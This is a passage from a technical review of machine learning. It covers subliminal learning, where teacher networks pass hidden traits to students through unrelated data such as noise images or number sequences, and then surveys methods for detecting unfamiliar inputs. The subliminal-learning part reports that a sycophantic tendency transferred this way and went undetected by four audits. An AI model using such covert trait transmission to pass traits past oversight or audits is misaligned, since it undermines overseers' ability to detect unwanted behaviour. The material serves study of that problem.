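M has one column for each auxiliary output, so the rank of MMᵀ can't exceed the number of those outputs. With a single auxiliary output, one noise image can move the class outputs on a given digit along only one direction. Li and colleagues call this the *ghost bottleneck*. In their experiments, accuracy rose sharply as they added auxiliary outputs, levelled off between 5 and 10, and never exceeded about 83%. The limit applies to one noise image at a time. Each noise image has its own M, so many images together can move the class outputs in more directions than there are auxiliary outputs.

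Transfer also depends on the choice of inputs. If G(x)G(u)ᵀ is zero, M is zero and nothing transfers. Li and colleagues argue that noise probes all directions in the hidden layer, while structured inputs affect only a few and leave this product close to zero for most digits. Uniform and Gaussian noise did give the highest accuracy. Real MNIST images did worse, and a constant grey image or digits with shuffled pixels did worse still.

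Real digits probably did worse because they resemble one another and keep probing the same few directions, while each noise image probes a new one. A near-zero product can't be the reason, at least in the network used, because the product is larger for digits. With one ReLU layer, G(x)G(u)ᵀ is x · u + 1 multiplied by a diagonal matrix that has a 1 for each unit active on both images. For two MNIST digits, x · u averages about 35. For a digit and a Gaussian noise image, it averages zero and is typically below 10 in absolute value.

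Madl's measurements support this reading. Let Δ be the total change in the teacher's hidden weights during training. If Δ is small, the teacher's auxiliary outputs on u differ from the student's by about H(u)Δ, where H(u) = A · G(u). The student's first update, averaged over the noise images, points along FΔ, where F is the average of H(u)ᵀH(u). The component of this update along Δ has the sign of

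Δ · FΔ = average of ‖H(u)Δ‖² ≥ 0

so the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to it. For a linear map with one output, F is the average of xxᵀ. With standard Gaussian noise, F is the identity matrix, and the first update points straight at the teacher's weights.

Madl used the cosine between the student's first update and Δ to predict how well the student would classify digits. Across 54 kinds of noise, the rank correlation between this cosine and the student's accuracy was 0.95. Neither the size of the update nor how closely the student ended up matching the auxiliary outputs predicted accuracy. Noise that varied mainly in overall brightness produced large updates but little transfer.

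The cosine also predicted accuracy well for high-pass noise, which varies only at a fine scale. Madl expected little transfer from this noise because digits look smooth, but the cosine was 0.056, which predicted an accuracy of 81.5%, and the student reached 82.5%. Fine-grained noise probably works because recognizing digits depends on edges and strokes. A cosine of 0.056 is well above the typical value of about 0.002 for two random directions in the space of 266,752 hidden weights.

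### From one step to many

The derivation by Li and colleagues makes strong simplifications:

- The outputs change in proportion to the weights, which holds only if the teacher ends its training close to where it started.
- The teacher takes a single step on a single image, and the result concerns the student's outputs on that same image.
- The student takes its first step, when its weights still equal the teacher's starting weights.

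Even then, ‖Mᵀr‖² may be zero, so the derivation rules out a step in the wrong direction but doesn't guarantee progress.

To cover longer training, Li and colleagues split the student's change on an image into three parts. The first comes from the teacher's steps on that same image and keeps the positive semi-definite form. The second comes from the drift of G as the weights change, and the third from the teacher's steps on other images. They argue that the first part accumulates while the other two behave like random noise and average out, but they do not prove that the noise averages out. A more serious problem is that they measure accuracy on test images, on which the teacher never trained, so the first part is zero for those images. Any gain on test images must come from the teacher's steps on similar training images, which their account treats as noise. Madl's version avoids this problem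 because it describes the movement of the weights as a whole and doesn't refer to any particular digit.

Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient for matching the auxiliary outputs with the gradient for classifying digits at each of many training steps. The cosine between the two was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075. Li and colleagues likewise found a noisy but persistently positive effect when the networks started from the same weights, and almost none when they started from different ones.

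Kitkana and Arora then removed from each update any component that helped with digits. The students still matched the auxiliary outputs equally well, but their accuracy on digits fell from 55.3% to 10.1%. This is good evidence that the weak alignment causes the transfer. The test may overstate the effect, because the students kept the components that made their digit classification worse.

*Liminal training* penalizes the student for moving its auxiliary outputs away from their starting values and gradually relaxes the penalty. It reduced the alignment early in training but lowered the final accuracy only to 49.0%.

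### Language models

In the better-known version of subliminal learning, a teacher language model gets a system prompt (instructions placed before a conversation) saying that it loves owls, then writes sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those sequences also comes to prefer owls. Li and colleagues repeated this with cats, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student named cats as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 3.1% before fine-tuning and 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher.

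The explanation for MNIST doesn't carry over directly to language models. A teacher with only a system prompt has the same weights as the student at the start, so Δ is zero and the derivation doesn't apply. Li and colleagues extend their account to language models by assuming that earlier training gave the teacher its preference, but the teacher in their experiment had only a prompt.

Blank and colleagues point out further differences between the MNIST and language-model results. The MNIST effect appears when the student trains all its weights with plain gradient descent. In their language models, the preference transferred only with both LoRA, a fine-tuning method that restricts the change in each weight matrix to a low rank, and an optimizer such as Adam that adapts the step size for each weight.

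They attribute the transfer in language models to *steering vectors*, fixed vectors that shift a model's behaviour when added to its encodings. They averaged the difference between the teacher's encodings with and without the prompt, and found that fine-tuning shifted the student's encodings in a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred. Steering the original model with the vector also predicted which of 16 animal preferences would transfer (rank correlation 0.75).

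On this account, the vector has two kinds of effect. Some relate to its meaning, such as mentions of cats, and filtering removes these from the data. Others arbitrarily change which numbers the model chooses, in ways specific to that model. A student built on the same model can recover the vector from the arbitrary effects alone, and it acquires the meaning along with the vector. This account fails for MNIST, where a student that trained only its biases, which is roughly equivalent to learning a steering vector, stayed near 10% accuracy.

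Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, agree that the signal is arbitrary but dispute the steering vector explanation. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The shift in preference grew 1.9-fold in Gemma 2B and 1.3-fold in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas the noise should have weakened the transfer if the teacher's choice of numbers depended on meaningful associations, such as one between cats and the number nine.

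In their experiments, students learned a steering vector only if the teacher itself had one added to its encodings. Students of prompted teachers acquired the preference without a matching vector. The two studies derived their reference vectors from different prompts, which could explain part of the conflict between their results, but not why a single vector trained directly on the prompted teachers' numbers failed to produce the preference. Hadley and Gultepe tested only two models, mostly on preferences for eight animals, and they caution that sensitivity to added noise doesn't prove that noise drives the effect in ordinary models.

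Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the fine-tuning method a larger role. The transfer was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. A student fine-tuned under Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt but in 12.9% without it, close to the original model's 8.9%.

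Subliminal learning can transmit part of a learned function as well as simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher language model to predict the outputs of a small random network, a function it couldn't have seen in earlier training. They then trained a student on the teacher's predictions for unrelated text, leaving out all digits. The student explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula.

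A steering vector trained directly on the task did as well as the student on similar inputs (39%). On inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training, it explained only 11% of the variance, compared with 29% for the student. A single vector therefore can't account for everything that transfers. These teachers learned their skill through fine-tuning, so their weights changed, as in the MNIST experiment. Transfer again required a shared base model. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to transfer a letter-counting skill from a Qwen model to a Nemotron model, the student did no better than a control.

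Some of the disagreement may arise because different traits pass from teacher to student in different ways. Madl fine-tuned teachers to favour one word, such as "seven", and trained students on the teachers' responses to random tokens, leaving "seven" out of the loss. In Pythia-410M, the probability of the excluded word still rose from about 0.007% to about 50%. The students learned to favour "eight" and "nine", whose output weights resemble those of "seven", and this raised the probability of "seven" too. When Madl edited the output weights to remove this resemblance, the probability fell below 0.1%. Separately trained models tend to develop similar relations between words, so this kind of transfer doesn't require shared starting weights. It doesn't require LoRA either, since these students were trained end to end.

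A tendency to agree with users' claims, including false ones, instead passed from teacher to student mainly through the hidden layers, where the student acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect. None of the four audits that Madl tried detected the tendency.

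## Detecting inputs that are badly encoded

A system that acts on its inputs, such as a medical classifier, needs a warning when an encoding is wrong. The usual tool is a detector, which gives every input a score and flags those on the wrong side of a threshold. Researchers mostly build and test detectors to find inputs unlike the training data, which is different from finding inputs whose encodings are wrong.

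### Unfamiliar and badly encoded are different things

An unfamiliar input can have a good encoding. In experiments by Träuble and colleagues, one autoencoder correctly reconstructed a large object at a small viewing angle, a combination missing from its training data. A detector that flagged this image as unfamiliar would be correct, but the flag would not help find badly encoded inputs.

A familiar input can also have a bad encoding. Kolling and colleagues found ordinary test photographs that two networks encoded differently and mostly misclassified. These photographs came from the same source as the training data, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would accept them all. The standard ResNet-50 that Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) used as a baseline in *One Model, Many Behaviors* misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet test photographs, and the detector would accept those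 too.

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that most detectors measure neither property. A detector built on a classifier measures whether the encoding is unusual or whether the classifier is unsure of the class. They trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their encodings overlapped heavily. A standard detector separated the dogs from images of the training classes barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537.

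AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other common measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs.

### Five common scores

Let z be the encoding at a classifier's last hidden layer, and let f = Wz be the class scores computed from it, ignoring biases. Five common scores are:

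| Score | Formula | Assumption about familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max over k of e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_r) | One class clearly wins |
| Energy | T · ln Σ e^(f_k/T) | The class scores are large |
| Feature norm | ‖z‖ | The encoding is long |
| Mahalanobis distance | min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) | The encoding is near the centre of a class |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖ | Some training encodings are close by |

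High values of the first three and low values of the two distances indicate a familiar input. T is a temperature the developer chooses, μ_c is the average training encoding of class c, Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix of the encodings, and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest training encoding.

The maximum softmax probability depends only on the differences between class scores. Class scores of (10, 0, 0) and (5, −5, −5) both give the first class a probability of 99.99%, but with T = 1 their energies are 10 and 5. Energy can therefore reflect the shrinking signal that Kang and colleagues found on unfamiliar inputs, even when the same class still has a high probability. The feature norm measures that shrinking directly, so it fails on inputs that make the encoding longer, such as the noisy faces in their study.

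Energy and softmax probability do not change when z changes in a way that leaves Wz the same. *CORE* (2026) calls this a fundamental blind spot of scores computed from the classifier's output. In a ResNet-50, z has 2,048 numbers and there are 1,000 ImageNet classes, so z can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any class score.

The two distance scores use the whole encoding. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an encoding is from a class centre relative to the usual spread in that direction. If familiar encodings have a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 0.5 along another, a displacement of 3 adds 1 to the score along the first axis and 36 along the second. Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a single Gaussian cloud, and all the clouds have the same shape. Nearest-neighbour distance does not require a particular shape, but it needs enough training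 encodings to fill the familiar region.

All five scores are computed from z, so none of them can recover a difference that the encoder has discarded. If feature collapse gives an unfamiliar input nearly the same z as a familiar one, all five will miss it.

### Why noise is often easy to flag and near misses are hard

A near miss, such as a dog given to the cat classifier, differs from familiar inputs in a few respects, while noise differs in many. Suppose familiar encodings vary independently in 100 directions with a standard deviation of 1. Their squared distance from the centre averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. A near miss shifted by 4 standard deviations in one direction has an average squared distance of 116, well within the normal range, giving an AUROC of only about 0.77. An input shifted by 1 standard deviation in every direction averages 200, and the AUROC is above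 0.999.

The near miss would be easy to detect if the developer knew which direction to check, since that direction alone gives an AUROC of about 0.995. Li and colleagues found the same problem in four ImageNet classifiers. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the directions most useful for a given test set raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and in the case they show, directions chosen for one test set made detection worse on two others.

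Noise isn't always easy to flag, however. In *A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.89 on uniform random pixels, but the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 99.6% of the noise images (the FPR95). Both figures are possible if the noise images all get about the same score, which is plausible because they are so alike. If 11% of familiar images score below that level, the AUROC is 0.89, but a threshold that rejects only the lowest 5% of familiar images accepts all the noise. Replacing each score with a linear prediction of it from the encoding reduced the FPR95 to 0.01%.

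*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested detectors on artificial images of the kind a failing camera might produce. Surprisingly many detectors struggled, particularly some that worked well on natural photographs. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 and likewise found that results varied more on artificial images and on simple ones like MNIST digits than on images that closely resemble the training data. A detector's results on photographs are therefore poor evidence of how it will handle noise.

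### Recent benchmark results

Benchmarks usually divide their test images into near and far sets. In the OpenOOD benchmark for ImageNet classifiers, the near sets (SSB-hard and NINCO) contain objects that resemble ImageNet classes, and the far sets contain plants, textures and varied web photographs. The first two rows of the table are from *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), which adds a second signal, PLUS, to an existing score. The last two are from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), whose detector uses CLIP, a model that encodes pictures and captions in a shared space.

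| Detector and familiar data | Near: AUROC (FPR95) | Far: AUROC (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability, ImageNet | 0.74 (82%) | 0.86 (52%) |
| Softmax probability with PLUS, ImageNet | 0.78 (69%) | 0.88 (44%) |
| CLIP detector, ImageNet | 0.84 (61%), NINCO only | 0.97 (18%), Textures only |
| CLIP detector, CIFAR-10 | 0.92 (37%), CIFAR-100 | 1.00 (0%), MNIST |

The CLIP detector separates digits from CIFAR-10 photographs perfectly but accepts 37% of CIFAR-100 photographs. CLIP learned from captioned web images, which probably included digits, so these test images may be familiar to it. The test measures whether a picture fits a list of class names, rather than whether it resembles the encoder's training data.

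Errors in the test sets account for part of the gap between near and far sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 images from each of the common sets and found that many contained an object from an ImageNet class, which makes them familiar by the benchmark's definition. These images made up 59.5% of the sample from a set of places, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 4.9% from one of the far sets. Removing them more than halved the FPR95 of some detectors. If 41.6% of SSB-hard images are really familiar and score like other familiar images, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 0.584 + 0.416/2 = 0.79 and an FPR95 of about 40%. Bitterwolf and colleagues avoided this problem in their own set, NINCO, by checking every image by hand.

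A test set can also be contaminated through the data used to fit the detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes evaluations that treat one of the classifier's training classes as unfamiliar. Unless the researchers withheld that class when fitting both the model and the detector, the result can reflect this leak rather than the detector's quality.

More accurate classifiers aren't reliably better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Across the 56 ResNet-50 models of Krumpl and colleagues, detection improved with accuracy up to the baseline's 76% and declined slightly above it (rank correlation −0.08). The researchers link the decline to training methods such as blending pairs of images, which raise accuracy but compress the encodings, so that familiar and unfamiliar ones overlap more. No single detection method was best for every model.

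Scores based on the encoding are also sensitive to the network's architecture. In *CORE*'s benchmarks, the performance of these scores differed more between convolutional networks and transformers than that of any other group of detectors.

### How much the last encoding can reveal

Li and colleagues tried to measure how well any detector could do using only the encodings. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the encodings of both familiar and unfamiliar images, and tested it on new images from the same two sources. Ordinary detectors aren't trained on unfamiliar examples, so the oracle's performance should be an upper bound on theirs. The oracle still made errors. Even with a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was below 95% on a difficult test set. They call this error irreducible for any detector that uses the encodings, which is a little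 strong because the oracle is linear and a non-linear classifier might separate the two groups better.

Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty have a different limit, because a classifier can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. A photograph showing several ImageNet objects is familiar, but the classifier is uncertain because more than one label fits. Uncertainty scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifier was also as confident about pictures of striped patterns as about familiar images. Across 14 ImageNet models, the average FPR95 of the common uncertainty scores was over 60%.

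A popular way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to measure uncertainty about the weights, for example by comparing several separately trained networks. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty disappears as the training set grows, even though the network can still receive unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment, a classifier fitted to fixed encodings of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as it received more training data.

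This argument applies to weights that the data can determine. MNIST's digits never determine the weights attached to the margin pixels, which are always black, so uncertainty about those weights would remain and could help flag noise. The argument is much stronger for near misses, which use the same directions as the familiar data.

If the last layer has discarded a difference, an earlier one may still have it. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, tested this with seven kinds of image model. With CLIP, they scored an image at layer ℓ by comparing its encoding I_ℓ with the encodings T_k of captions such as "a photo of a cat":

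score_ℓ = max over k of e^(cos(I_ℓ, T_k)/τ) / Σ e^(cos(I_ℓ, T_r)/τ)

where τ is a temperature. The intermediate encodings pass through CLIP's existing final projection, so the method needs no training. A single intermediate layer rarely did better than the last one. Averaging the scores of three to six layers, always including the last, worked better. To choose the layers without unfamiliar examples, they took the combination whose scores on familiar images were most concentrated, as measured by the entropy of a histogram.

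With ImageNet as the familiar data, combining layers lowered the average FPR95 from 42% to 31% on four far sets and from 85% to 75% on the near sets, where the AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.76. However, the FPR95 on one set of scenes rose from 37% to 46%. Supervised transformers hardly benefited, and the best combination of layers depended on the familiar data. Earlier layers can therefore recover some lost information, but the detector still accepted three quarters of the inputs from the near sets as familiar.

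### Likelihood fails in the opposite direction

Instead of scoring a classifier's encodings, a detector could flag images to which a generative model assigns a low probability density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the density it assigned to images from other sources. The results are in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher density.

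| Images given to the CIFAR-10 model | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| Uniform grey | 0.589 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 3.464 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 |

The model assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to new photographs of the kind it was trained on. The average gap was about 3,300 bits per image, with 3,072 pixel values in each image. The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on MNIST digits, but not when the researchers swapped the two datasets. Two other kinds of generative model, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference.

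On this test, random pixels are easy to flag and a blank grey image is the hardest case. Nalisnick and colleagues explain the preference for simple images with an approximation. If two sources p and q have the same average image, the difference in their average log density under the model is about

½ · Tr(H · (Σ_q − Σ_p))

where Σ_p and Σ_q are the covariance matrices of the two sources, H is the curvature of the model's log density at the average image, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If the log density curves downwards like a Gaussian's, H is negative, so the source with less variance gets the higher density. House numbers have about the same average as CIFAR-10 photographs but less variance in all three colour channels.

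For a simplified version of Glow, the approximation predicts this ordering whatever the model's weights are. It also predicts that reducing an image's contrast raises its density, and this happened for both sources. But the approximation is crude, and in the full version of Glow the gap came mainly from a term that measures how the network stretches space around the image.

### Why the most likely point is not a typical one

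Even a perfect density model can rate unfamiliar inputs as more likely. Take a standard Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. Its log density is

ln p(x) = −392 · ln(2π) − ‖x‖²/2

The log density of a 784-dimensional standard normal distribution is −720 nats (units of the natural logarithm) at the origin. For a sample, ‖x‖² is the sum of 784 squared standard normal variables, so it averages 784 and lowers the log density by an average of 392 nats, to −1,112. The density at the origin is therefore about 10¹⁷⁰ times that of a typical sample.

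Samples nevertheless almost never fall near the origin. Their length is about √784 = 28, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, and the probability of a sample landing within 14 of the origin is below 10⁻¹⁰⁸. This happens because the volume at distance r from the origin grows like r⁷⁸³, which outweighs the falling density until r is about 28. The shell at that distance contains almost all the probability and is called the *typical set*. More generally, the typical set consists of the points whose log density is close to its average, which is minus the distribution's *entropy*.

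Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, use it to explain the failure. If a model P scores inputs from a source Q, their average log density is

−KL(Q‖P) − H(Q)

where KL measures how far Q is from the model and H(Q) is the entropy of Q. The second term doesn't depend on the model. A source with very low entropy can therefore score higher than the training data, even if it is far from the model.

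For example, let P be the standard Gaussian above, and let Q be a Gaussian with the same centre but half the standard deviation, so that Q sits inside P as the house numbers sit inside the familiar distribution. KL(Q‖P) is 249 nats and H(Q) is 569 nats, so inputs from Q have an average log density of −818 under P. Samples from P average only −1,112, even though P is the true distribution of the training data.

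Entropy may not be the whole explanation. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that if house numbers could never occur among the training photographs, a perfect model would give them a density of zero. Real models give them high densities, which suggests that poor fit also contributes.

One remedy is to flag inputs whose density is too high as well as too low. In the Gaussian example, the log density of a sample has a standard deviation of about 20, so the origin is almost 20 standard deviations above the average and would be flagged. But the vector (1, 1, …, 1) has a length of exactly 28, which gives it the average log density, so it passes the test even though no sample from the Gaussian would look so uniform.

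*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) checks more than length. It uses a generative model to convert each image into the noise the model would have generated it from, then tests whether the numbers in that noise look Gaussian and independent. The vector of ones would fail the Gaussian test. The method has trouble with images that have constant backgrounds, which don't map to typical noise even when they come from the same source as the training data.

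Another remedy is to divide the density by that of a second, more general model. H(Q) then cancels in the average, which Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem think may explain why such ratios work well. Li and colleagues similarly argue that the relevant quantity is the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine. Suppose that familiar inputs are numbers from a Gaussian centred at 0, and unfamiliar ones from a Gaussian centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by the true density of the familiar numbers gives an AUROC of 0.86. Scoring them by a Gaussian centred far to the left, which is a terrible model of the familiar numbers, gives 0.92, because it scores lower numbers as more familiar, and that is the best order when the unfamiliar ones are on the right.

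The second model stands in for p(x | unfamiliar), so choosing it amounts to guessing what unfamiliar inputs look like.

### Detection is impossible without assumptions

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied how far this problem can be avoided in principle. In their setting, a learner receives n familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones, and must produce a rule that accepts or flags inputs. If a share α of the test inputs is unfamiliar, the rule's risk is

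(1 − α) · (error on familiar inputs) + α · (error on unfamiliar inputs)

Their full definition also counts errors in classifying the familiar inputs. Detection is *learnable* for a family of possible situations if the learner's expected risk approaches the lowest risk possible with its available rules as n grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the family.

The first impossibility theorem covers the family of all situations, where detection is not learnable for any set of rules that contains at least two rules flagging different inputs. The problem is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose that a fraction α of all inputs is unfamiliar, and that one image makes up 10% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones. Flagging it adds 0.1 · (1 − α) to the risk, while accepting it adds 0.5 · α, so flagging is better only if α is above 1/6. The familiar examples contain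 no information about α, so no learner can make the right choice in every case.

Fang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for AUROC, which doesn't depend on α. The number example shows why. With the same familiar data, the best score ranks low numbers as more familiar if the unfamiliar Gaussian is centred at 2, and high numbers as more familiar if it is centred at −2.

A second theorem covers situations where familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide. Detection is still not learnable under three conditions:

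- For every input, at least one available rule flags it.
- There is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept.
- The set of rules has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can split into accepted and flagged in every possible way.

Ordinary neural networks generally meet the last condition. A finite VC dimension makes learning possible in classical learning theory, but it isn't enough here.

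For detectors that use a fully connected network with a softmax or energy score, Fang and colleagues prove that, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, a suitable architecture exists if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even for MNIST-sized images the network would be far too large to build. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10¹⁸⁸⁸ such images, and when there is one familiar class, the network must be able to represent almost every way of sorting them into familiar and unfamiliar. That would take more than 10¹⁸⁸⁶ 32-bit weights.

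### Guarantees for inputs that are far away

Detection becomes possible if unfamiliar inputs are always more than some distance τ from all familiar ones. Fang and colleagues showed that nearest-neighbour detection then works if all possible inputs lie in a bounded, closed region, as pixel values do. Garov and Chaudhuri's rule, which doesn't need such a region, accepts an input if it lies within τ of any training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because none is that close. It may reject some familiar inputs, but fewer as the training examples fill the familiar region.

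Garov and Chaudhuri also distinguish *uniform* from *non-uniform* learnability. With uniform learnability, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy is known in advance and holds for every situation in the family. With non-uniform learnability, the learner always finishes, but the number of examples it will need isn't known in advance. Their distance rule gives non-uniform learnability, and also gives uniform learnability if the familiar data lies in a region of known maximum size.

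The number of examples needed may still be enormous. If the familiar region is four times as wide as τ, covering it takes roughly 4ᵈ examples in d dimensions. That is about a million if the data lies on a 10-dimensional surface, but about 10⁴⁷² if it fills all 784 dimensions of pixel space. The developer also has to know τ.

Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide but the distance between them is unknown, detection is not even non-uniformly learnable, whatever rules are available. For every learner, there is a situation in which its expected risk is at least α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar, or 25% if α is one half. Fang and colleagues had conjectured that detection is learnable if some available rule makes no errors and the rules have finite VC dimension. The counterexample uses rules that each accept every number between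 0 and 1 except one. These rules have VC dimension 1, but after any finite number of familiar examples, infinitely many candidates for the excluded number remain.

Near misses can be learnable if one of the two distributions has a smooth density. The condition, called Hölder continuity, is

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ C · ‖x − y‖^γ

with known constants C and γ. If the familiar density is zero at every unfamiliar input and can't change quickly, few familiar inputs lie close to unfamiliar ones. A learner can then estimate the density and accept only the regions where it is high enough. Real images may not satisfy this condition, since Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem consider it unlikely that they have a density in pixel space at all. If they lie on a thin surface, the condition would have to hold for the unfamiliar inputs instead.

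The table summarizes what can be guaranteed from familiar examples alone, when the best possible rule makes no errors.

| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Learnable without a known sample size | Learnable with a known sample size |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | No | No |
| They are always more than a known distance apart | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
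| They never coincide, and one has a density of known smoothness | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never coincide, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| As above, and the familiar data has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

A region is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. Digit images don't form a convex region, because the average of an image of a 1 and an image of a 0 is usually not an image of a digit.

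Uniform random pixels violate even the first assumption, but they produce a digit so rarely that the violation doesn't matter in practice. The theorem about overlap is a serious obstacle only when the overlap has substantial probability, as it may for near misses.

A detector's false-alarm rate can be guaranteed without any of these assumptions. Suppose a developer uses any familiarity score to rank 1,000 familiar inputs that weren't used in training, then flags new inputs that score as less familiar than the 50th least familiar of them. If ties are negligible, a new familiar input will trigger an alarm with a probability of 50/1001, or about 5%. This holds even for a useless score. Without further assumptions, the detector could catch any share of unfamiliar inputs, from none to all.

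The distance guarantees also apply only in the space where the assumption holds. Photographs of cats and dogs may be well separated as images, but their encodings overlapped in the classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so a distance rule applied to those encodings would have no guarantee.

These results don't guarantee that an accepted input is encoded correctly. A developer can estimate how often encodings lead to wrong answers on familiar data by checking a labelled sample, but that estimate doesn't apply to unfamiliar data. A detector that flags every unfamiliar input would also reject the ones that the network encodes well.

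## Training encoders to handle unfamiliar inputs

A detector can reject a badly encoded input, but improving the encoding requires changing how the encoder learns. The ordinary loss does little to constrain how the encoder represents inputs outside the training data, so each method in this section adds something to training that constrains those encodings further.

### Noise on the training images

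The simplest addition is noise. At each training step, the developer adds fresh random numbers to the pixels of every image but keeps the target the same. For a linear unit with weights w and target y, noise ε with a standard deviation of σ per pixel changes the expected squared error to

E[(w · (x + ε) − y)²] = (w · x − y)² + σ² · ‖w‖²

The extra term, σ²‖w‖², pushes the weights attached to MNIST's black margin to zero, so the unit learns to ignore the margin. Without it, those weights would keep their random starting values, because they appear nowhere else in the loss.

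In a non-linear network, a small amount of noise adds a similar penalty, σ²‖J(x)‖², where J(x) is the network's Jacobian. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) found that this penalty alone doesn't reproduce the effects of noisy training. They trained autoencoders with one hidden layer to reconstruct clean CIFAR-10 photographs from noisy copies. With enough noise, most hidden units stayed off for any given photograph, and many responded to local patterns such as edges.

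The proposed explanation starts from the ReLU threshold. The noise that reaches a unit has a standard deviation of σ‖w‖. Noise switches the unit on 0.13% of the time if its sum is normally three standard deviations below zero, and 31% of the time if it is half a standard deviation below. Training therefore lowers each unit's bias, so that the unit is off for most images and far above the threshold for the few it helps encode. Two units with the same weights also receive the same noise, so their errors add up, and training pushes units to specialize in different features.

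A unit trained this way blocks noise only up to about the strength used in training. If its bias is three standard deviations of the training noise below zero, pure noise three times as strong switches it on 16% of the time. Bricken and colleagues make no claim about robustness to adversarial images.

Noisy copies also stay fairly close to their originals. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves an MNIST image by about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, while a uniform noise image is about 15.7 away from a typical digit. Training on noisy digits therefore does little to determine how an encoder handles uniform noise.

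Noise can still help with other kinds of shift. It helped with new cube colours in Dittadi's robot experiments, where encoders that handled such shifts also tended to work well on the real robot. One plausible reason is that noise hides the fine detail that differs between rendered and real images, so the encoder has to rely on coarser features that both share. Noise can't hide a coarse change, such as a new object in the scene.

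### Training the network to be unsure

Another method adds a second set of images that belong to none of the classes, called auxiliary outliers. The classifier learns to spread its probability evenly over its K classes when it receives one. With training images x, labels y, outliers u and a weight λ, the loss is

loss = average of [−ln p_y(x)] + λ · average of [−(1/K) · Σ ln p_k(u)]

If P is the density of the training images and Q that of the outliers, minimizing this loss separately at each input gives the ideal prediction

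p_k(x) = (P(x) · P(k | x) + λ · Q(x)/K) / (P(x) + λ · Q(x))

Suppose there are ten classes, λ is 0.5 and an image's class is certain. If the two densities are equal at that image, the ideal confidence is 70%. If the outlier density is ten times the other, the ideal confidence is 25%. If both densities are zero, the formula becomes 0/0, so the loss doesn't determine the prediction, as was also the case without outliers.

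The method therefore works on inputs that resemble the chosen outliers, but it can do worse than chance on others. In the example of familiar numbers centred at 0, a linear detector trained with outliers centred at 2 treats higher numbers as less familiar. If the unfamiliar numbers at test time are centred at −2 instead, its AUROC is 0.08, where chance is 0.5.

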